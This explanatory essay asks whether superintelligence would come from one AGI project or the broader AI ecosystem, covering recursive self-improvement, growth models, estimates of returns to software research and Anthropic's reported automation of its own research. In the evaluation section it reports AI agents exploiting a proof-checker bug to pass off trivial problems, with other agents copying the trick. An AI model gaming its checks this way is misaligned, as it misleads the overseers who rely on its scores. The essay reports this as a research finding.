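# Whether superintelligence would come from one AGI project or from the wider AI ecosystem

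## The question and the answers given to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people routinely do. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI more capable than large organisations of humans across a very broad range of tasks. Nobody has built a superintelligence as of December 2026. Many researchers expect that AGI would lead to one, but they disagree about whether it would come from one AGI project or from the wider AI ecosystem.

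Some people expect superintelligence to come from a single project, meaning one organisation, usually a company or a state programme, that builds AI under unified direction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Others expect it to come from the ecosystem, which is all the developers, AI systems, chip makers, investors, users and institutions that together produce and use AI. Every project is also part of the ecosystem, so the disagreement is about how much one part could do by itself.

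The answer matters for safety work. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that most current methods for keeping AI under control are meant for a single powerful system. A developer can test one system before releasing it, but nobody can do the same for an ability that appears across a network of systems with many owners. The answer also matters for politics. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), fast enough AI-driven software improvement could concentrate power in one country or even one company.

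### What would count as superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place AGI at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Their rough threshold for ASI is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that finishes in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of that size is comparable to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The imagined experts have only the technology and knowledge of 2010, because a group with later tools could in principle build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

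This bar excludes systems that excel in one domain, such as AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It does not specify what the system consists of. Genewein and colleagues chose to compare ASI with large groups partly to avoid having to distinguish an individual from a collective. They write that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, much as companies today run many copies of one language model at once.

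The philosopher Nick Bostrom had drawn finer distinctions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example, which the website organism.earth reproduces in *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, is an emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain. Running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

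The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry, following Bostrom, defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Companies and academic fields are collective intelligences, but they don't qualify because they are among the current systems that a superintelligence must exceed. A firm staffed by millions of AI copies would qualify if it far outperformed all current systems across those domains.

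A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster at the work they can do. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees would not be able to learn algebra even if their troop were larger or they thought faster.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom thinks the three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks at first but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. For example, a collective of fast researchers might design a mind of higher quality. One project could own any of the three, including the collective kind, which is easy to forget when contrasting "one AI" with "many AIs".

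### Three accounts of where it would arise

The one-project account starts from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all their successors. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement: AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

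Good's argument includes a first machine but no competitors, and it does not show that the gains would stay with one owner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to explain how they could in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which describes an "extremely local takeoff". In this scenario, a few leading projects keep most of their research secret, and their AI designs differ so much that improvements to one are of little use to another. One AI reaches self-sustaining improvement first, perhaps only seven days ahead of its nearest rival, but its abilities grow so fast that this lead becomes a large technological gap. Yudkowsky leans towards this scenario, mostly because he expects very large returns from reinvesting intelligence in building more intelligence. Bostrom likewise argued that a fast explosion favours a single winner unless the projects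 collaborate extensively beforehand.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed studying how people produce AI systems and what tasks those systems perform as services, rather than picturing superintelligence as a mind with its own goals. On this view, a flexible collection of services could have general intelligence even though no single service does. Tomašev and colleagues name Drexler as a forerunner of their hypothesis that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of narrower agents that has a general ability none of them has alone. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas go furthest in this direction in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), calling the vision of one titanic, self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". They expect intelligence to grow "like a city" as eight billion people interact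 with an even larger number of AI agents. Their argument is mainly historical. They say that language, writing and institutions made humanity more intelligent by connecting minds, without improving individual brains.

The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in a debate that began in 2008, expects the whole economy to speed up. In a 1998 paper, which Yudkowsky summarises, Hanson modelled a world in which the owners of computers can turn them into skilled labour by running brain emulations. Output in that world doubles in months. Because Hanson did not try to model a machine cleverer than any human, Yudkowsky treats economic acceleration and the intelligence explosion as separate theses. They are still rival answers to where superintelligence would arise. An economy growing that fast might reach superintelligence through contributions from all its parts, and Hanson doubts that one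 small project could out-innovate the rest of the world.

Hanson and Drexler both describe an outcome with many AI systems, but Drexler focuses on what a very capable system would consist of, and Hanson on where the improvements come from.

### Four technical pathways

Genewein and colleagues divide the subject by technique. They describe four pathways from AGI to ASI:

- *Scaling.* Developers keep adding computing power, data and model size. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute, the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.
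- *Paradigm shifts.* Researchers find new architectures or new ways of training. Such breakthroughs are very hard to forecast, though people would probably look for them harder if scaling stopped working.
- *Multi-agent collectives.* Many AGI systems divide work among themselves and achieve together what none could alone. A central planner might direct them, or they might organise themselves through something like a market.
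- *Recursive improvement.* AI systems take over more and more of AI research. Progress might then explode or peter out, or do anything in between, and no historical precedent exists to which anyone could fit a forecast.

Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several of these pathways at the same time, and gains on one may compound with gains on the others. For example, a lab with more computing power can run more copies of an AI researcher, and those copies, working together, may find a training method that gets more out of the same chips. Even if individual systems got stuck near human level, growing compute would still allow someone to run millions of them. Genewein and colleagues think such a group might be superhuman through scale alone, though they consider it an open question which kinds of problem this would work for.

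Each pathway is compatible with both answers. A multi-agent collective can run in one company's data centre under central command, and recursive improvement can happen across the whole field. In one version described by Genewein and colleagues, AI systems produce papers, proofs and software tools that save effort for any later system with access to them, whoever built it.

### Source, location and control

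People who ask whether superintelligence would come from one project or from the wider ecosystem often treat three questions as one: where the improvements come from, where the resulting capability is located, and who directs it.

Suppose a company trains a superintelligence in its own data centre. NVIDIA designed the chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The training data includes text that millions of people wrote, and many of the methods come from papers by universities and rival labs. The improvements came from all over the world, but the capability is in one place, and one board of directors decides how to use it. Two people can agree on all these facts and still describe the case differently, because someone who cares about innovation will call it a product of the ecosystem, while someone who worries about a takeover will call it a single project.

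Conversely, one lab might make the decisive advance by itself and then release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Thousands of organisations would soon be running it, and nobody would direct them all.

However, the answers tend to be correlated. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by what the AI systems are improving, and asks who would hold power in each.

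| What AI improves | Who would control the process | Concentration of power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software only | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for the semiconductor supply chain | Lower |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | The same owners, the supply chain and many other parts of industry | Broadly spread |

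The more the process depends on factories and suppliers, the more parties have some control over it. This link is weaker in the middle row, where chip companies in several countries would be essential to progress but the owners of the AI would keep direct control. Yudkowsky made a related point that the local and global scenarios differ along many dimensions, which need not go together. For instance, projects might keep their research secret and still remain closely matched.

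The many-systems accounts mostly describe where general ability would be located, which doesn't settle whether one project would build it. A patchwork of agents with one owner would have general ability in the network rather than in any single agent, but it would still be one project's product. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a developer could deliberately build a modular AGI and add safeguards along the way, but they worry more about a patchwork that forms without anyone planning it.

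### "Can" and "must"

"Superintelligence can come from one project" and "superintelligence must come from the ecosystem" contradict each other, but they require quite different evidence.

The claim that a single project can produce superintelligence is about possibility, so one real case would prove it. Until then, the best support is a mechanism in which every step looks feasible with resources that a single project could obtain. The route need not be likely or the fastest. Even if a network of agents spread across the economy reached superintelligence first, a centrally directed lab might still have reached it two years later.

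The claim that superintelligence must come from the wider AI ecosystem rules out every single project, whatever its methods and budget, so one counterexample would refute it. No number of past cases can establish it. Evans and colleagues may well be right about how human intelligence grew, but their forecast is conditional on AI following the path of those earlier transitions. To establish the stronger claim, someone would have to identify something that superintelligence requires and that no single organisation could make or buy.

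Most people in this debate don't claim that either route is impossible. Tomašev and colleagues write that AGI "may" begin as a patchwork, and they read Drexler as saying that coordinated services are a more likely source of superintelligent capabilities than a single agent. Yudkowsky "leans" the other way. Hanson finds the lone project implausible, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. The useful evidence for such claims is how much a lab's AI speeds up the lab's own research, how quickly rivals catch up, and how much a group of agents gains over one. Such evidence could make the one-project route look improbable without ruling it out.

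Much also depends on what "come from" means. If buying chips from TSMC is enough to make the ecosystem the source, then the claim that superintelligence must come from the ecosystem is trivially true, because every modern technology has suppliers. If running the finished system on one company's servers is enough to make that company the source, then the claim that it can come from one project is almost as trivial. The question worth arguing about is whether one project, buying its inputs as any firm does, could itself make the improvements that take AI from human level to superintelligence.

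## How one project could improve its own AI into superintelligence

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo people at designing machines. His argument has a gap, because each machine could design a better successor without the improvements ever adding up to much. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain stays below 20 points. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

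Yudkowsky framed this as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. He called the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

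The neutron count doubled that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had brought k to 1.0006 by themselves, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion corresponds to the prompt case because the AI improves by rewriting its own software or using existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. One project could conceivably run such a loop by itself. A loop that needed new factories to get k above 1 would be slower and would involve many other firms.

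Yudkowsky set out arguments for very different values of k. One argument for k below 1 is that many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each linear gain in performance, so an AI that invests w units of work in itself might get back only log(w). If w is 1,000, it gets back about 7 units, and reinvesting those raises the next return by less than a hundredth of a unit. An argument for k slightly above 1, which Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson, is that the world economy is full of intelligent agents reinvesting their discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades.

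Yudkowsky's own argument for a k well above 1 starts from evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to improve. His second point is that agriculture, science and computers each helped people make further discoveries, but nobody could use these advances to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. This seems stronger than the argument from evolution, which he himself calls "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection works so differently from a research lab that the difficulty of evolving brains is weak evidence about the difficulty of improving algorithms.

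### Going round the loop

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines what would happen if a project had an AI that could do all the work of its human researchers. The paper holds the number of chips fixed, so all improvement has to come from software. Software here means everything except the hardware, including model architectures, training methods, data, and "scaffolding", the programs around a model that let it use tools or work in several steps. If progress keeps accelerating without more chips, Eth and Davidson call it a software intelligence explosion.

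First, the AI proposes changes to its own software. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so a lab that has just finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that a lab could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a frontier model from early 2025, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But each copy may get much less done than a human researcher. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

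The copies then test their ideas in experiments, which also need chips, and this limits how many ideas they can try at once. But many experiments can be small. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

After the experiments, the project has to decide which changes were improvements. It might score the modified models on a set of tasks and keep only the changes that raise the score.

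Next it trains a successor, which for the most powerful models has meant running large data centres for several months. If every generation took that long and was only somewhat better than the last, progress would be slow however good the ideas were. But a project can use some of its gains to save time. If the AI made training 30 times as efficient, for example, the project could use a factor of 10 to train a larger model and the remaining factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to about three weeks. It could also improve the scaffolding or fine-tune an existing model, neither of which requires a long training run. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

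The successor then takes over the research. It is a better researcher than its predecessor, or cheaper to run, so the project starts its second round with more research capacity than it had for the first. No step requires a second project if the first one has enough chips and its AI can do all the work.

### Better designs and better data

The most obvious way for an AI to improve its successors is to write better code and designs. Genewein and colleagues compare this to genetic evolution, because a system's design determines how intelligent it could become with ideal data and enough computing power. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to search for better programs. It has found improvements to the circuits of production chips and faster ways to multiply matrices, the main operation in neural networks.

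An AI can also improve without changes to its design by using data that earlier systems saved, such as proofs and tools. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture. Their clearest example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations and found better moves than its neural network would have picked without searching. The network then trained on the search results, and the improved network helped the search find still better moves. AlphaZero became superhuman at all three games this way, with no change to its design. Something similar may work with language models if developers train the next model to give immediately the answers that its predecessor reached only after long reasoning.

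Training a model on its own output only works if the saved data is better than what the model would normally produce. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained naively on their own output stop improving and can get worse. AlphaZero avoided this because the rules of the game determine who won, but much of research has no comparably clear way to judge results.

Evans and colleagues argue that intelligence grows by connecting minds. Human history fits this argument because human genes change slowly, so almost all the recent growth in human ability had to come through culture and cooperation. But an AI can change its own design in an afternoon. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that design changes could matter much more for AI than genetic changes have for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared. If so, human history is a poor guide to whether one project could improve its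 AI by itself.

### The simplest growth model

Each improvement adds research capacity, but it also uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain tend to be harder to find. A small model can show which effect wins. Let $S$ be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, and let $I$ be the total research effort so far, both starting at 1. Then

$$S = I^r$$

The exponent $r$, the returns to software research, is the number of times efficiency $S$ doubles when cumulative research effort $I$ doubles. Once AI does all the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to $S$, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

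To double $S$, the project has to multiply $I$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new work as the one before, and the project has twice the capacity to do it. So each doubling takes $2^{1/r}/2$, or $2^{1/r-1}$, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the results are:

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
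| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | about 20 months |
| 1 | the same | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 510 years |

When $r$ is 1, growth is exponential, as in Fermi's reactor. When $r$ is 0.5, progress never stops but soon becomes too slow to matter. When $r$ is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into $6/(1-0.71)$ months, and $S$ becomes infinite after about 20 months.

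No real system can reach that point. With $r = 2$, the tenth doubling would take about eight days and the twentieth about six hours, and experiments and training runs cannot keep shrinking at that rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes this point about the loop's "generation time", the physical time each cycle takes. Super-exponential progress would probably end when that time cannot get any shorter. $r$ must also fall eventually, because a fixed stock of chips presumably has some best possible software, and $r$ drops to zero as a project approaches it. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the curve to bend into an S-shape, but nobody knows when. Whether the project reaches superintelligence depends on how many doublings come before the bend. In the example with $r = 2$, the project is already about a thousand times more efficient after ten doublings.

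The speed at the start matters too. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software efficiency was doubling about every 6 months in early 2025. They guess that full automation would cut this to a month or two because so many more researchers would be at work. If the first doubling takes one month and $r$ is only 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress keeps slowing down, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

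### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate $r$ from the period when humans did nearly all the research, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. If both grow steadily, $r$ is the ratio of the two growth rates. In one of Eth and Davidson's estimates, the median class of algorithms improved by 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, giving an $r$ of 4. They advise particular caution with this estimate.

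They give more weight to an analysis of image recognition by the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle.

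Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. They raise $r$ by up to a factor of 2 because fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply the gains from better training, and perhaps by another factor of 2 because efficiency figures largely miss new capabilities. This gives a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. They then lower it to roughly 0.5 to 2, because researchers were getting more chips every year and some of the historical gains may have depended on them. These corrections are judgement calls, and any one of them could move an estimate of 1.4 far from the threshold or across it.

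Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates of $r$ for Epoch AI by counting published papers. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but they distrust the data. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea inspired by computer vision, and a count of language-processing papers misses the work behind it. They therefore also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, and their growth figures for that method imply an $r$ of just under 1.

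Ho and Whitfill also calculate what happens if computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and people for the rest. With a fixed number of chips, the effective returns fall to a third of the original estimates, all below 1. So whether a software explosion is possible may depend on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. They suggest testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much they discover.

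Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that most software progress might come from better data, and much of the rest from a few innovations that help only at large scale. Some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and correcting this makes an intelligence explosion look more likely. But if a project needs larger and larger training runs to benefit from new ideas, it will struggle to keep improving on a fixed stock of chips.

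Tadepalli (2026) gives the newest estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli objects that the simple model treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the project ends up waiting for humans to do the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

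For capability, Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation nonprofit METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. Tadepalli combines its growth with data on how long such tasks take people, and gets capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, the main evidence is the fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates based on training and divides by the growth of staff at leading labs, which gives an $r$ of only 1.07. In a simulation that varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of runs, a figure Tadepalli stresses is not a probability. The share was 0% among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves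 out limits on experiments and on training new models, so its results don't establish that a project would get past them.

Tadepalli collects earlier estimates as well, including one for computer vision by Davidson and Houlden (2025) and one for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues (2024):

| Estimate by | Field or method | Central $r$ | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
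| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, with adjustments | – | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed chips |

Nearly all the ranges for $r$ include 1, so we can't tell from the data whether progress would speed up or slow down. But unless $r$ is far from 1, this makes only a limited difference to how long the first thousandfold gain takes. In the simple model with a first doubling of 6 months, that gain, which is about ten doublings, takes about four years if $r$ is 1.07, five years if it is 1 and seven years if it is 0.9.

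None of these figures measures what one isolated project could achieve. OpenAI's progress drew on academic research and other labs' ideas, and a project that relied only on its own work would lose that help. The loss might not matter much after full automation. Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research, few of them at the frontier. A project with the equivalent of millions of top researchers would do most of the world's AI research itself.

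*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader model that includes research in other sectors and the money that higher output provides for further research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. Because that result depends partly on the rest of the economy, it only partly supports the one-project account. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop by itself about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration.

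### Research gets harder

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. This is the best-known evidence for diminishing returns, and people often cite it as a reason to expect self-improvement to stall.

Genewein and colleagues reply that a lab could multiply its AI researchers by 18 within hours by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks by installing more. A lab can take chips away from other work only once, however. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, as they estimate, growth alone would produce the same increase in a little over a year. But that estimate includes hardware spending and better chips. If software efficiency triples each year and the chips stay the same, an 18-fold increase takes about 2.6 years.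 That is still much shorter than the roughly four decades it took for the number of chip researchers to grow that much.

The 18-fold increase in research effort is also less discouraging than it sounds, because it is just over four doublings. Computing power per dollar has historically grown about 1.5-fold a year, which is more than 20 doublings over four decades. That gives five or six doublings of output for each doubling of effort, so chips had an $r$ far above 1 even though each researcher was achieving less and less. Davidson's earlier estimates for hardware are similar, at about 5 to 7, though Eth and Davidson say they may be somewhat too high. Diminishing returns are compatible with an explosion because AI researchers can be copied and may multiply faster than the problems get harder. An $r$ below 1 would stop the loop, and the record for chips doesn't prove that software's $r$ will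 stay above 1.

### Evaluation may not keep up

Each time the loop repeats, someone or something has to judge whether the new system is better. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem. If the test is flawed, a powerful optimiser will tend to find the flaw, and the project will train successors that get higher scores without being more capable. They describe a study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on unsolved problems, though some reported the cheating and eventually organised a boycott.

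That happened in mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable. Checking gets harder once a system surpasses the people who grade it, because they no longer have a human solution to compare its work with and are too slow to review everything it does. In theory, a machine could wait to change its code until it had proved that the change was an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a "Gödel machine" in 2003, but it would need complete knowledge of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it could prove.

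Nobody has yet designed a practical test of general superhuman intelligence. Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI systems create new tests automatically, for instance by competing with each other, or judging the systems by open-ended results such as scientific progress. Scientific progress is hard to fake, but it gives slow and noisy feedback for a self-improvement loop that is supposed to run in weeks.

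Some improvements don't need such a test. A lab can check whether a new method reaches the same score with half the computing power, even if nobody understands why it works. Better judgement about which research directions to pursue is much harder to verify, since the results may take years. A project might therefore become very good at running more copies of its AI for the same money long before it could reliably improve each copy's judgement.

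### Thorstad's objection

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), argues that there is too little support for the growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. An EA Forum summary of the article lists five reasons for doubt. The first is that exponential or hyperbolic growth over a long period is an extraordinary claim, which deserves very little credence without very good evidence. Another is that good ideas become harder to find, as in drug and agricultural research, where the returns to spending have fallen rapidly.

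Thorstad also examines the arguments meant to meet this burden. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Thorstad thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. A system could become much more intelligent without improving as much at designing its successor. Bostrom argued that much skilled design work would go into improving AI and would produce large gains. Thorstad finds that many of Bostrom's examples only describe what rapid improvement would look like, and that others, such as the suggestion that AI may be a single software insight away from an intelligence explosion, restate the hypothesis.

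One reply is that growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns, as the model above shows when $r$ is 2. This is correct, but Thorstad needs diminishing returns only as one reason to start out sceptical, and the other side still has to show that $r$ is high enough and will stay there. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, tries to show this with philosophical replies and empirical evidence, and concludes that people should take the hypothesis more seriously than they have lately. The estimates of $r$ support the hypothesis better than the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom do, because they are at least measurements. However, they come from past data, and their wide ranges around 1 fall well short of the extraordinary evidence that Thorstad asks for.

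Another reply is that an AI project could matter enormously without sustained hyperbolic growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change the abilities of AI models within a short time in ways that matter for safety. A project could also reach superintelligence without such growth, because the threshold that Genewein and colleagues propose, outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, is a finite distance from AGI. Ten or fifteen doublings might be enough, even if each took slightly longer than the last, as long as the project's many AI researchers could work together about as well as the experts would.

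## How much of their own research the leading labs have automated

All the estimates of returns to software research come from years when humans did nearly all the work. AI systems have since taken over a growing part of it. Most published figures on this automation come from Anthropic and concern its Claude models, so outsiders know much more about this lab than about its competitors.

### Who writes the code

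According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase as of May. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that can write, run and edit programs.

The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Claude and other automatic tools also produced some of the remaining lines, so human engineers typed less than a fifth of the code. The company's leaders have given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

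Neither number measures how much faster the work went. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive as before, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

Anthropic also counted the lines of code merged per engineer. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code don't measure quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

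Some of the extra code is for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a human four years. The fixes were useful but didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because it would never have assigned anyone to the job for that long.

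Newer figures come from the securities filing Anthropic made in October 2026, before its planned stock market listing. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) puts Claude's share of the code at 90%. The news site Infobae reported from the same filing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and that the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

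An increase from 8 times to 45 times in one quarter would be more than fivefold, and Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to have gotten five times as much done in the summer as in the spring. The two figures may measure different things, since the June figure covers only merged code and describes the typical engineer. Agents that work longer without supervision may also write far more code for each useful result. In either case, lines of code have become a poor measure of the speed of research.

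### What the staff think

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude extra jobs like the 800 fixes.

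Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) considered an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

The answers are also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one strict reading, in which AI is as useful to Anthropic as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. It calls a gain of that size very unlikely. An employee might well finish a typical coding task in a quarter of the time and still spend most of the day on work that Claude barely speeds up.

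### Running experiments and choosing them

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Scoring the result requires no human judgment, only timing the code and running the checks. But the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the code was at the start, and Anthropic warns against treating the gain as a speed-up of real training.

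In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, though humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

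Both tasks came with a clear goal and a score. To test judgement, Anthropic took real work sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course for a while. It then showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

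Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51% of 129 comparisons (about 66). In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so in 64% (about 83).

This result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement. A model could often win by suggesting any sensible alternative. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, partly to check that the judge wasn't biased towards Claude. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases. A model that took over every decision would therefore avoid some mistakes but replace some good choices with worse ones, and the net effect would depend on how often researchers go wrong.

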